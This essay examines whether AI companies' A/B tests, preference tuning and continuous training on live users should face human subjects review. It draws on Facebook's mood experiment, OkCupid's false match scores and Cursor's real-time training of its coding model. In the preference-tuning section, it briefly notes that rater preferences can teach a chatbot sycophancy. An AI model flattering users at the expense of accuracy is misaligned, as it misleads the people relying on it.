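# Should AI Systems That Learn From Live Users Be Reviewed as Human Subjects Research?

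## What human subjects review requires, and how AI systems learn from their users

AI companies learn from their users by showing two versions of a chatbot to different groups and comparing the results. They also train models on users' ratings, and a few update a model several times a day based on what users do with its output. Before running the same kind of test, a university researcher would normally have to submit the plan to an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on people in the United States. The researcher would usually also need the participants' informed consent, while a private American company usually needs neither IRB review nor consent. Informed consent means that people agree voluntarily, knowing what the study involves, what its risks are, and that they may refuse or leave.

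The user's experience can be identical in the two cases, but whether federal rules require review depends on who runs the test and who pays for it. The Common Rule, the main federal policy on human subjects research, applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund. The case for extending review starts from this difference in how similar tests are treated. Opponents start from the review procedures, which were developed for medical and behavioural studies with a written plan and a list of participants, and may suit a constantly changing product poorly.

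### The Belmont principles

The rule grew out of medical scandals. In 1932, the US Public Health Service began following several hundred poor Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama. It deceived them about their care and left them untreated until 1972, long after penicillin had become the standard cure. At Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, researchers deliberately gave children hepatitis to study the disease. Congress set up a national commission in 1974, and its *Belmont Report* (1979) set out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. This principle is the basis for requiring informed consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing the remaining risks against the benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains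 from it, and therefore whom researchers choose as subjects.

The commission addressed the boundary between research and practice before setting out its principles. A doctor who tries a new treatment purely to help one patient is practising medicine, while one who sets out to test a hypothesis and draw general conclusions is doing research. The commission thought that an activity with any element of research should be reviewed. Product development can be hard to classify in the same way, because a company may be improving its service and testing a hypothesis about people at the same time.

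The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) based its regulations largely on the commission's work. In 1991, more than a dozen other departments and agencies adopted the same core text, known as the Common Rule.

### Whom the rules bind

The scope clause in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) applies the Common Rule to research on people that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, provided that the agency has formally adopted the rule for such research. An "institution" can be public or private, so a company that tests a chatbot with a grant from one of these agencies has the same duties as a university. The rule does not cover an ordinary product test that a company pays for itself.

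Universities often go further than the regulation requires. Institutions that do federally supported research must give the government a written assurance that they will comply. Since the 2018 revision, those assurances cover only research that the federal government conducts or supports, as Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, noted in a summary of the changes. A psychologist with no federal money may therefore need review only because the university's own policy requires it. Under Fresno State's *Federal Regulations & Policy for Research Subjects*, for instance, researchers must enter all research into the university's review system, exempt or not. So part of the difference between universities and companies comes from institutional choice, and a company could make the same choice without any change in the law. Some states and foreign countries also have their own rules, which the Common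 Rule leaves in force.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate regulations on consent and review for clinical investigations of the products it oversees, such as drugs and medical devices, and these apply regardless of who funds the research. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access Payment* (2026) describes how review boards, many of them commercial, already oversee industry-sponsored trials that have no federal funding. A federally funded study that tests an FDA-regulated medical product may have to satisfy both sets of rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). An AI company therefore needs a board's approval to run a clinical investigation of its system as a medical device, but ordinarily doesn't need it to test a general-purpose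 chatbot, even if many people ask the chatbot about their health.

### Research, human subjects and minimal risk

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Generalizable knowledge means, roughly, findings meant to hold beyond the people or organisation studied. Development, testing and evaluation can all count as research, whatever the sponsor calls the programme. Whether they do depends on what the investigators set out to learn. An engineer who compares two versions of a chatbot only to decide which one to ship can argue that the result concerns that product alone. But the same experiment could also be designed to find out whether flattering answers make people lonelier, which is a general question.

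HHS deems four kinds of activity not to be research: journalism and similar scholarship about particular individuals, public health surveillance, criminal investigation, and certain national security operations. Product testing is not on the list, so a company that denies doing research has to base its argument on the phrase "generalizable knowledge". The scope of that phrase is debatable. SACHRP, the committee that advises HHS on these rules, interpreted it more broadly than many developers would in its recommendation *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022).

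A living person becomes a human subject when an investigator obtains and studies information through an intervention or interaction with them, or uses private information that identifies them. "Intervention" includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes, and replacing someone's chatbot with a different one without telling them seems to be an example. Private information includes what people provide for a specific purpose and reasonably expect not to become public. A chat log attached to an account would usually qualify, but the same log without names or account numbers might not, because the test is whether the investigator can readily work out who the person is. The Congressional Research Service reports that AI is making it easier to re-identify supposedly anonymous data, which makes this test harder to apply. The rule requires the agencies to re-examine the meaning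 of "identifiable" at least every four years.

Under the third relevant definition, a study poses minimal risk if the probability and magnitude of the harm or discomfort that researchers anticipate are no greater than those people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. This standard is ambiguous for a product that people already use every day. If talking to a chatbot is part of daily life, a company could treat the product's existing risks as the baseline and conclude that almost any modification poses minimal risk.

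When a review board weighs risks against benefits, it considers only those that result from the research, not those of treatment people would have received anyway. If the same rule were applied to software, the board would compare the version under test with the version the user would otherwise have had.

The definition also doesn't account for the number of people exposed. Suppose a change carries a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm for each user. In a laboratory study of 200 people, the expected number of serious harms is 0.0002. If a company gives the same change to 100 million users, the expected number is 100, although the risk to each person is the same. A board that followed the definition literally would classify the two the same way, but it could still consider the larger number when judging whether the researchers had exposed people to unnecessary risk.

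### The exemptions

The rule exempts eight categories of research from its main requirements. Two of them come close to what AI companies do.

One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults. These must be brief, harmless and painless, with no likely lasting effect and no reason to expect offence or embarrassment. The regulation's examples include playing an online game. The data must also meet one of three conditions: the researchers record it without identities, its disclosure would not harm the subjects, or a board carries out a limited review of the privacy protections. Most importantly for companies, subjects must agree beforehand to the intervention and to any deception. An unannounced test on users would fail this condition even if it changed only the length of a reply.

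The other exemption covers secondary research, which reuses information collected for a different purpose. It applies, among other cases, when the information is public, or when the investigator records it in a way that doesn't readily identify people, doesn't contact them and doesn't try to re-identify them. Training a model on old conversations could qualify if the company had properly removed users' identities. That takes more than deleting account names, because people tell chatbots where they work and what illnesses they have.

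Surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour form a further exempt category, subject to similar conditions on the data. The remaining categories cover ordinary teaching methods, evaluations of public benefit programmes, taste tests of food, and the storage and reuse of identifiable data under "broad consent", a general permission for future studies. UAMS's *Revised Common Rule to Bring Welcome Changes to Exempt Status Research Categories*, written for staff at an Arkansas medical university, warns that even exempt studies get some oversight from the university's board.

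### What a board decides

An IRB must have at least five members, including at least one from a scientific field, at least one from outside science, and at least one with no tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may not take part in its review, except to supply information. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and the institution's officials cannot approve a study the board has not approved.

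To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks through sound design, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. The choice of subjects must be equitable. The board also checks how researchers will obtain consent and, where appropriate, protect privacy and monitor the data for signs of harm to subjects. Children and others vulnerable to pressure need additional safeguards.

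Review boards are instructed not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. A board reviewing an experiment on how chatbots persuade voters would consider what happens to the people in the experiment, but not what a company or a government might later do with a more persuasive chatbot. Many critics of AI worry more about those later uses.

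The board approves a specific research plan, and researchers must report proposed changes and wait for approval before making them, unless a change is necessary to remove an immediate hazard. A single experienced reviewer can approve minor changes. This works tolerably for a study that changes twice a year. How well it works for a model that changes several times a day depends on whether the board treats each checkpoint (a saved version of the model) as a new change or approves the updating procedure as a whole.

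Consent has detailed requirements. Researchers must open with the key reasons why someone might or might not want to take part, in language the person can understand, and must explain the purpose, procedures, foreseeable risks and expected benefits. They must also make clear that refusing or leaving carries no penalty. A board may waive consent, however, if it finds and documents that the study meets all of these conditions:

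1. The research poses no more than minimal risk.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the work with the identities removed.
4. The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
5. Where appropriate, the subjects receive relevant information afterwards.

The board cannot waive consent for storing or reusing a person's identifiable data if researchers asked that person for broad consent to do so and the person refused.

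The waiver is important to the argument over companies because it means that review would not require a consent form for every trivial test. A comparison of two button colours would probably qualify. So might a test of two styles of answer, where telling people about the comparison would change how they behaved. But the second condition limits the waiver, because asking for consent might only drive away some users or delay a release, and neither obviously makes the research impracticable.

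### A revision under way

HHS is planning to change the Common Rule, but the 2018 version remains in force. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, HHS wrote that it was "considering revising" the rule to reduce the burden on investigators and boards, for example by clarifying terminology, widening exemptions for some low-risk research, and making review of trivial changes to a study plan more flexible. The Association of Public and Land-grant Universities' *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) listed the project at the proposed-rule stage in July. A hostile commentary, *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), reported on September 20 that HHS was still working on the proposal and also meant to redefine "undue influence", the improper pressure that can undermine consent.

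None of the changes HHS has described would bring companies' own product tests under the rule. The changes generally move towards less review of low-risk work, which makes extending the rule to private companies less likely in the near term. But easier handling of small changes would also weaken one practical objection to reviewing software. The Congressional Research Service raises the narrower question for Congress of whether existing protections are enough when developers reuse identifiable private information to build AI applications.

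### Four ways of learning from users

"Learning from users" covers several practices that expose different people to different things.

In an A/B test, a company shows randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. For example, it might give 5 percent of its users a chatbot with a warmer tone, leave the rest with the usual version, and compare the share of each group that returns the next day. Because the groups are random, a difference larger than chance would explain is evidence that the tone caused it. The company does not yet know how the new version will affect the people who get it, and usually neither group knows about the comparison. An A/B test is the simplest kind of deployment experiment, which is a deliberate test of an AI system on people who are using it for their own purposes.

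Preference tuning trains a model to produce responses that people rate or choose more highly. For example, a chatbot shows a user two drafts of an email, and the user's choice goes into the next round of training. In a common method, developers first fit a second model that gives every response a score, *r*. They adjust the scores until they predict people's choices, using the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

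If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and if response A leads by one point, its chance is about 73 percent. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, using the score as its reward signal, the number that rates each response during training. The users who make the choices contribute their judgement and often their conversations. The training affects everyone who uses the next version, including people who never rated anything. If raters like flattery, the chatbot will tend to learn sycophancy, a habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests.

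Online learning continuously updates a model using data from the live product. For example, a code editor company retrains its suggestion model every few hours based on which suggestions programmers accept. The company deploys a version of the model, logs what users do, and converts the log into rewards, perhaps +1 for an accepted suggestion and −1 for a rejected one. It then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make rewarded suggestions more probable, and deploys the new version. Users supply the training data and then use the updated model, sometimes on the same day. This process doesn't require a control group or a stated hypothesis, and a flaw in the reward can affect users before anyone notices it.

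A chatbot can personalise its replies by storing a user's history, without changing the model's weights. For example, it might keep a note that a user is vegetarian and leave meat out of the recipes it suggests. The software adds the note to the model's input when that user returns, so it doesn't change the replies other people get. The risks fall mostly on that user, who loses privacy if the notes leak. The notes may also gradually reinforce whatever mood or belief they record. The company learns nothing general this way unless it studies the stored histories across many users.

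These practices often occur together. A company may tune a model on ratings, run an A/B test on the result, and draw on stored histories in both groups, so each activity needs judging more than the product does.

### Four questions for each case

For most company tests, the answer to the first question below is no, which ends the inquiry under federal law. The other three questions are still worth asking because they show what a board would have had to decide if the rule had applied.

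1. **Does any rule bind this actor?** Federal funding or an FDA-regulated product can bring a company in, and so can a state or foreign law or a university partner's policy.
2. **Is the activity research?** The answer depends on whether the people running it set out to learn something that holds beyond their own product.
3. **Are the users its subjects?** They are if investigators study information that they got by intervening in users' experience or interacting with them, or if they use private information that identifies them.
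4. **Is the risk minimal, so that a board could waive consent?** Minimal risk is necessary for a waiver but does not suffice, since the other four conditions apply as well.

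## Facebook's emotion experiment and OkCupid's false match scores

Two disclosures in the summer of 2014 showed the public how differently the rules treat universities and companies. In June, a Facebook employee and two Cornell researchers published an experiment in which Facebook had withheld emotional posts from hundreds of thousands of users. In July, the dating site OkCupid announced that it had told badly matched users that they suited each other very well. Neither company had asked the users beforehand, and no IRB had approved either experiment.

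### Withholding posts from 689,003 people

Facebook's News Feed shows each user a selection of friends' posts, because friends usually write more than one person can read. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) used the feed to test whether moods spread between people who have no direct contact. Laboratory studies had found that people pick up each other's moods in person. The online evidence was only correlational, and some researchers suspected that friends' good news makes readers feel worse by comparison.

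For one week in January 2012, Facebook ran two experiments at once on 689,003 people who used the site in English. One reduced the positive posts in their feeds and the other reduced the negative posts. Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and used the same method for negative posts, so a complaint about being "not happy" could count as positive. Each time a user in the first experiment loaded the feed, the software omitted each positive post with a probability between 10 and 90 percent, based on the user's ID number. The omitted posts stayed visible on the friend's own page and might appear the next time the user loaded the feed. The experiments did not affect private messages.

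Each experiment needed its own control group because 46.8 percent of posts contained positive words and 22.4 percent contained negative ones. A user who lost 10 percent of the positive posts lost about 4.7 percent of the whole feed, so a matching control user lost 4.7 percent of posts at random. In the experiment that removed negative posts, control users lost 2.2 percent. Without these controls, the researchers could not have separated the effect of changing a feed's emotional content from the effect of shortening the feed.

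About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something during the week. The researchers compared the percentages of positive and negative words in their posts, which totaled more than 122 million words. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is considered small.

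| Posts Facebook withheld | Change in positive words | Change in negative words | Words written, relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points (*d* = 0.02) | +0.04 points (*d* = 0.001) | 96.7% |
| Negative | +0.06 points (*d* = 0.008) | −0.07 points (*d* = 0.02) | 99.7% |

A fall of 0.1 percentage points is one fewer positive word per thousand. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so the main effect was one fewer positive word for every five people.

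The researchers counted words rather than asking people how they felt, so people may have just matched the tone of their feeds. Average word counts also cannot reveal a rare harm. If the gloomier feed had seriously harmed one person in 50,000, about three people in the group that was shown fewer positive posts would have been harmed, and the averages would have looked the same.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock argued that even tiny effects mattered at Facebook's size. They estimated that an effect of *d* = 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013, and they suggested that the findings were important for public health. The study is harder to defend as harmless when the researchers thought it worth publishing partly because the total effect was large, even though the effect on a typical user was trivial.

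Facebook's experiment was human subjects research under the Common Rule's definitions. The researchers wanted to learn how emotions spread in general, and they collected data by changing what people saw. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* (The Atlantic, 2014) includes a statement in which Facebook described its research as a way to improve its services and added that none of the data was tied to a specific person's account. Separating the data from accounts would not have exempted the study from the definition, because the data came from an intervention.

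### Consent, Cornell and the journal

The three researchers wrote that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts before opening an account, and that this acceptance constituted informed consent. The version in force during the experiment dated from September 2011. Kashmir Hill reported in Forbes that Facebook obtained permission for "research" on users only four months after the experiment. The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study Source* (2014) lists her article and both versions of the policy. The law professor James Grimmelmann pointed out in *As Flies to Wanton Boys* (2014), a post on his blog The Laboratorium, that even the later version fell far short of the Common Rule's requirements. That version mentioned research in a list of internal operations, described no procedures or risks, and gave users no way to opt out.

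Cornell's role took longer to establish. According to an early report, an IRB had approved the study because Facebook already filtered feeds routinely. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), later gave a different account, which Retraction Watch reproduced. She said the authors had told her that they had Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset", meaning that Cornell had considered only the analysis of data Facebook already held.

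When they prepared the paper, the authors stated that Cornell's IRB had determined that the project did not fall under the university's human research programme, because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. The journal eventually published that statement, and Cornell confirmed it. The board therefore never considered whether the risk was minimal or whether to waive consent.

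Its reasoning is hard to reconcile with the paper, which credits all three authors with designing the research and only Kramer with carrying it out. If the Cornell researchers helped plan the manipulation, the dataset was "pre-existing" only in that Facebook had finished collecting it by the time the board was asked to review it. The paper does not date their involvement. Cornell's press release also named a federal funding source, which would have strengthened the case that the Common Rule applied, but the university later said it had named the source in error.

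PNAS requires its authors to follow the Common Rule. In July 2014 its editor-in-chief wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the rule when it collected the data, and that the rule did not prevent the authors from using the data. The editors had therefore thought it appropriate to publish the paper. Verma still called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining consent and letting participants opt out. The journal did not retract the paper. Because a company had collected the data, the journal could publish data that a university could not have collected without review, and other authors could use the same gap.

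An IRB might well have allowed the study if it had reviewed the plan. Michelle Meyer, a scholar of law and bioethics, argued within days that a board could legitimately have done so by waiving consent. The difficult condition for a waiver is that the research could not practicably be done without one. Telling users that Facebook would hide cheerful posts to see whether this made them gloomier could easily have changed what they wrote, but a vaguer request to join a study of the News Feed might not have.

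A board could still have required Facebook to notify participants afterwards and to exclude anyone whose account gave an age under 18. It could also have asked whether hiding only negative posts would answer the research question well enough. Review would probably have changed how Facebook treated its users more than it would have changed the findings.

### OkCupid's three experiments

A few weeks after the Facebook paper became news, OkCupid's president and co-founder defended such tests in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014). He wrote that every website experiments on its users because nobody really knows how to build a website. He then described three experiments that OkCupid had run.

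On January 15, 2013, OkCupid removed all its photographs for seven hours to promote a new blind-date app. Rudder compared that day with a normal Tuesday rather than randomly assigning users. When the site restored the photographs, 2,200 people were in conversations that had begun without photographs, and those conversations "melted away".

In another test, OkCupid hid the written text of a small sample of profiles half the time it showed them, so each profile got one set of ratings for the picture alone and one for the picture with the text. Rudder concluded that the text accounted for less than 10 percent of what people thought of each other.

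The last experiment concerned the match percentage, OkCupid's estimate of how compatible two people are. The percentage predicted which users would get on, but Rudder worried that it worked only because people believed it. The company told pairs whose true score was 30 percent that it was 90 percent. These pairs sent each other more first messages and were more likely to reach four messages, the company's threshold for a real conversation. OkCupid then told well-matched pairs that they were a bad match. Conversations were most likely when a pair was a good match and had been told so, but Rudder thought that belief in a match worked about as well as a real one. He did not say how many people received false scores. The company told them the correct scores after the experiment.

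OkCupid's experiment is less clearly research than Facebook's. Checking whether the match formula works is product testing, but a psychologist might ask whether people like each other because they were told they would. The users were subjects either way, because the company changed what they saw and studied what they did.

The likely harms were modest. Someone shown a false 90 percent could waste an evening with an unsuitable stranger. A falsely low score could do more harm, because the people who passed each other over would never know what they had missed, and a correction weeks later might come too late. OkCupid still did more than Facebook by sending corrections, since Facebook never told its subjects that they had taken part.

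In an interview for WNYC Studios' *An Imperfect Match*, Rudder placed the false scores on a continuum with routine changes. When OkCupid adjusts the weight of a variable in its formula, it has to test the new version against the old one, so some users get different numbers. But a score from a revised formula is still the company's honest estimate, while the false 90 percent score was not an estimate at all and worked only as long as users believed it was. One of the first readers to comment on Rudder's post, who had run psychology experiments, accepted the tests of photographs and text as A/B testing but called the third experiment "just lying to people".

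### Grimmelmann's case against both companies

Grimmelmann became the most persistent critic of the two experiments. He objected that both companies had experimented without the consent and review that academics would typically need for similar work.

Grimmelmann then answered the usual defences. He considered consent by clicking "I agree" a "legal fiction" that courts accept because online business would be difficult otherwise, and users who click learn nothing about an experiment. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock had stressed that software did the counting and that no researcher read anyone's posts. Grimmelmann replied that this would matter if the danger lay in being observed, but here it lay in the treatment. Nobody would call a drug trial harmless because only a computer knew who had received the placebo. He thought the argument that Facebook manipulates its feed every day showed only how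 little people had come to expect of the company.

Grimmelmann sets out his position most fully in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015). The most pressing danger he saw was "IRB laundering", in which an institution bound by the rules avoids both review and consent by handing enough of the work to one that is not. The charge fits Cornell's role in the Facebook study but not OkCupid's experiment, which had no university partner. The term also suggests an intention to evade the rules, which nobody has shown in Cornell's case, since only Facebook could alter the News Feed and a Facebook scientist led the work. But whatever anyone intended, under Cornell's reasoning academics could help design an experiment that their own board might reject, let a company run it, and analyse the results without review.

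Academics still rely on companies as intermediaries between them and their subjects, sometimes with a review board's agreement. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* reports an experiment in six countries that used Meta's advertising platform to compare messages encouraging Covid-19 vaccination. The researchers did not seek consent. The IRB at the University of Texas at Austin exempted the study because all contact with the public went through the platform and the researchers saw only aggregate figures. A board did see the plan, so this was not laundering in Grimmelmann's sense, and the risk of a vaccination advert is low. But the board's reasons concerned who handled the data, and Grimmelmann had rejected that kind of answer in the Facebook case.

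For companies themselves, Grimmelmann wanted the Common Rule's protections to extend to corporate research on social media users, with review boards inside the firms. AcaWiki's summary of the article adds that he saw undisclosed experiments as a possible deceptive trade practice, which would give the Federal Trade Commission grounds to demand disclosure. It also records his complaint that Facebook had included minors without telling their parents. With a colleague, Leslie Meltzer Henry, he asked Maryland's attorney general to act under a state research law as well. Both companies denied wrongdoing, according to the University of Maryland's *Was Facebook's Secret Experiment Illegal?*

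Grimmelmann suggested in a later blog post that the anger came partly from different habits. Academics are used to designing experiences for research participants and companies are used to designing them for users, but users often don't notice that anyone has designed their experience. This helps explain why Rudder expected the public not to mind, though it doesn't settle whether the public was right to object.

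### The A/B illusion

Michelle Meyer thought much of the objection was mistaken. Meyer (2015) wrote that it can be more ethical to run an A/B test without consent than to follow one's intuition and impose version A on everybody. Meyer used the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to see risk, uncertainty and unequal power in an experiment but overlook them in an untested change that a company makes for all its users. On this view, the ordinary News Feed was also an untested policy, because Facebook had always decided which posts to hide without knowing how its choices affected people's moods.

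*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people judge this way in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read a short story about a decision and rated how appropriate it was on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wants to reduce infections from catheters. Some participants read that the director would print safety precautions on the back of every doctor's badge, others that the director would hang them as posters, and the rest that the director would randomly assign patients to one or the other. The badges scored 3.93 on average and the posters 4.35, but the experiment scored only 2.74.

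The pattern recurred in six of seven further scenarios, including genetic testing, self-driving cars and retirement plans, with an average effect of *d* = 0.44. The exception was basic income. In another story, a doctor either prescribes one of two approved blood-pressure drugs to all patients or assigns the drugs at random. The gap was still large (*d* = 0.96), even though nobody had a reason to prefer either drug. When the researchers moved the story to a walk-in clinic, where chance already decides which doctor and therefore which drug a patient gets, the gap shrank but did not disappear. Health professionals reacted much like everyone else.

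None of the scenarios said that anyone had consented. The researchers classified written comments from four of the experiments. Among people who read about a test, 18 percent complained about missing consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a policy for everyone. This is the best evidence for Meyer's view, because the patients had no more choice under a policy than in a test. But none of the scenarios involved a social network, a dating site, or anything like a company lying to its customers.

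Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition*. In six studies, participants judged either changes in a company's policy or experiments that tested those changes. Under the plan the researchers registered in 2018 for one study, participants would rate whether it was okay for Amazon to do what the story described, on a scale where 1 meant "really bad" and 4 meant "okay". People seemed to judge an experiment by its worst component. When they accepted every policy in an experiment, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they also rejected the experiment, though less strongly than the policy itself.

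The same researchers thought that the earlier result was partly a statistical artefact. *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) explains why with an example. Suppose that 30 percent of people cannot eat dairy and a different 30 percent cannot eat peanuts. A dessert with dairy is unacceptable to 30 percent, as is a dessert with peanuts, but an experiment that hands out one or the other at random is unacceptable to 60 percent, even if nobody objects to experiments themselves. Researchers should therefore compare each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the option they like less.

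Meyer and colleagues could not make that comparison, because each of their participants had rated only one option. Dietvorst and colleagues approximated it for seven scenarios. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies, found a correlation of 0.33 between the two ratings, and used this figure to pair up the original answers. The experiments then averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policies 3.44, so the experiments were not rated lower. Dietvorst and colleagues did not reanalyse the hospital and drug stories, but they objected to the wording. In the hospital story, for example, only the experimental version made the director seem to know of two ways to save lives and withhold one from each patient.

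Heck, Chabris and colleagues, a team that included Meyer, responded in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020) by having 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower on average than the policy each person liked less. For retirement plans, the experiment averaged 3.36 and the less-liked policy 3.77. In the fifth scenario, about self-driving cars, the experiment scored higher. Across all five, 24 percent of participants called the experiment inappropriate while objecting to neither policy. The experiment ranked worst of the three choices for 44 percent of participants, but best for 37 percent.

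Later replications did not settle the dispute. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) recounts that Mazar and colleagues reproduced the effect when they closely repeated an original study, then ran six studies with altered scenarios and concluded that it did not generalise. Bas and colleagues argued that the six studies had changed too many things at once to tell which change mattered, and that some measures had shown the aversion anyway.

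A minority of people, then, do seem to object to randomised comparison itself, at least in some settings, and its size depends on the scenario and how it is worded. That makes public anger an unreliable guide to whether an experiment was wrong. The anger of 2014 may still have had good grounds, though. Dietvorst and colleagues thought both experiments angered people because they included policies that were objectionable on their own, such as lying to customers about their matches. If OkCupid had announced that it would show false scores to every user, it would very likely still have been criticised.

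### When the reply works

Meyer's argument is strongest when a company would be entitled to give either version to everyone and doesn't know which is better. Suppose a site has two possible designs, one of which would cause serious distress to 40 people a month if everyone used it, and the other to 10. If the company guesses and gives everyone one design, it can expect 25 cases a month on average, and a wrong guess means 40 a month until someone notices. If it gives each design to half the users, it can also expect 25 cases in the first month (20 from one half and 5 from the other). The test therefore adds no expected harm, and it lets the company prevent later cases by moving everyone to the safer design.

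The calculation changes if the company already has good reason to suspect one of the designs. If it is 90 percent sure which is safer, giving everybody that design produces 13 expected cases in the first month, while the test still produces 25. The additional harm falls on people who have not agreed to bear it, and the company has to justify it by what it will learn. Meyer and colleagues accept this limit, noting that many ethicists would reject a trial that assigns people to a treatment already known to be inferior, and that it is often reasonable to demand consent before anyone imposes an untested policy.

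The argument also assumes that the company measures the harm and acts on the result. OkCupid counted messages, which would not show whether someone had a miserable evening. A test that tracks only how much people use a product can lead a company to choose the more harmful version.

Facebook's experiment is harder to judge. The outcome was uncertain, because one theory held that friends' cheerful posts lower people's spirits, in which case hiding them would have helped. But the researchers were testing for emotional contagion, which predicted that users who saw fewer positive posts would become more negative. There is also no sign that Facebook was considering a gloomier feed for everyone, so one of the two "policies" apparently existed only for the experiment. Hiding negative posts is easier to defend on Meyer's grounds, because a company might reasonably have offered that version to all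 its users.

Meyer's argument does not cover OkCupid's false match scores. Although the outcome was unknown, the company had no right to give everyone false scores, because users relied on the score as an honest estimate. Survey participants sometimes tolerate deception, but a false score still conflicts with the Belmont principle of respect for persons, because it misleads the people who receive it about a choice of their own. OkCupid deceived people much less when it hid a profile's text from half of its viewers, and Meyer's reasoning covers that test fairly well.

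In a July 2014 comment in *Nature*, Meyer and several co-authors also warned that misjudged criticism would drive social trials underground. Puschmann and Bozdag (2014), in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, recorded the same fear of a chilling effect, along with Kramer's public apology for the distress the study had caused. In *Bit by Bit*, his book on digital research, the sociologist Matthew Salganik reports the view that companies kept running such experiments but stopped talking about them, though the debate may also have helped prompt the internal review process that Facebook later set up. Grimmelmann had conceded in his first post that strict limits on academic research would push it into industry, where oversight is weaker.

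It is hard to establish how many experiments companies kept private, because those experiments leave no public record. But companies do have an incentive to withhold results, and lawmakers would strengthen it if they extended the Common Rule to companies unchanged. The rule defines research partly by whether it is designed to produce generalizable knowledge, and publishing a finding about human behaviour is the best evidence that a company was seeking such knowledge. A company that kept the result to itself could call the same experiment product testing.

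## Cursor's coding model: is continuous training on users research?

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. Unlike Facebook and OkCupid, whose experiments ended, it has trained a model on its users in a cycle that can repeat several times a day. The model, Composer, writes and edits code at a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, posted on the company's website by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes the cycle. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by making rewarded behaviour more likely. The post contains no finding about human psychology, so it is harder to decide whether the phrase "generalizable knowledge" applies to it than to Facebook's paper.

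### The five-hour cycle

Cursor trains Composer through a form of online learning. Its software collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current version and turns them into reward signals. After updating the weights, the company runs automated tests on the new version, including its own benchmark of software engineering tasks. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version to users. The process takes about five hours.

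Cursor has a technical reason to update its model quickly. Feedback is most useful when it concerns replies from the version being adjusted. Training on feedback about an older version is more likely to strengthen a habit past the point where it helps. The feedback is also noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions.

Most of Composer's training involves no users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases, further pretraining to improve the model's knowledge and then large-scale reinforcement learning. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, which work well because software can closely imitate a programmer's computer. Imitating the programmer is much harder, and Jackson and colleagues gave this as the main advantage of training on real users.

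Cursor reported an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5 among people using Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and waiting time fell by 10.3 percent. If users had kept 80 of every 100 edits before, a relative rise of that size would mean they now kept about 82. The post doesn't include the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error, so it is hard to know how reliable these gains are.

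Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, has no newer figures for training on live users. It focuses on synthetic tasks, and says Cursor used 25 times as many of them as it did for Composer 2. By November, Cursor's website listed Grok under "Models", so the March description may no longer match what the company runs.

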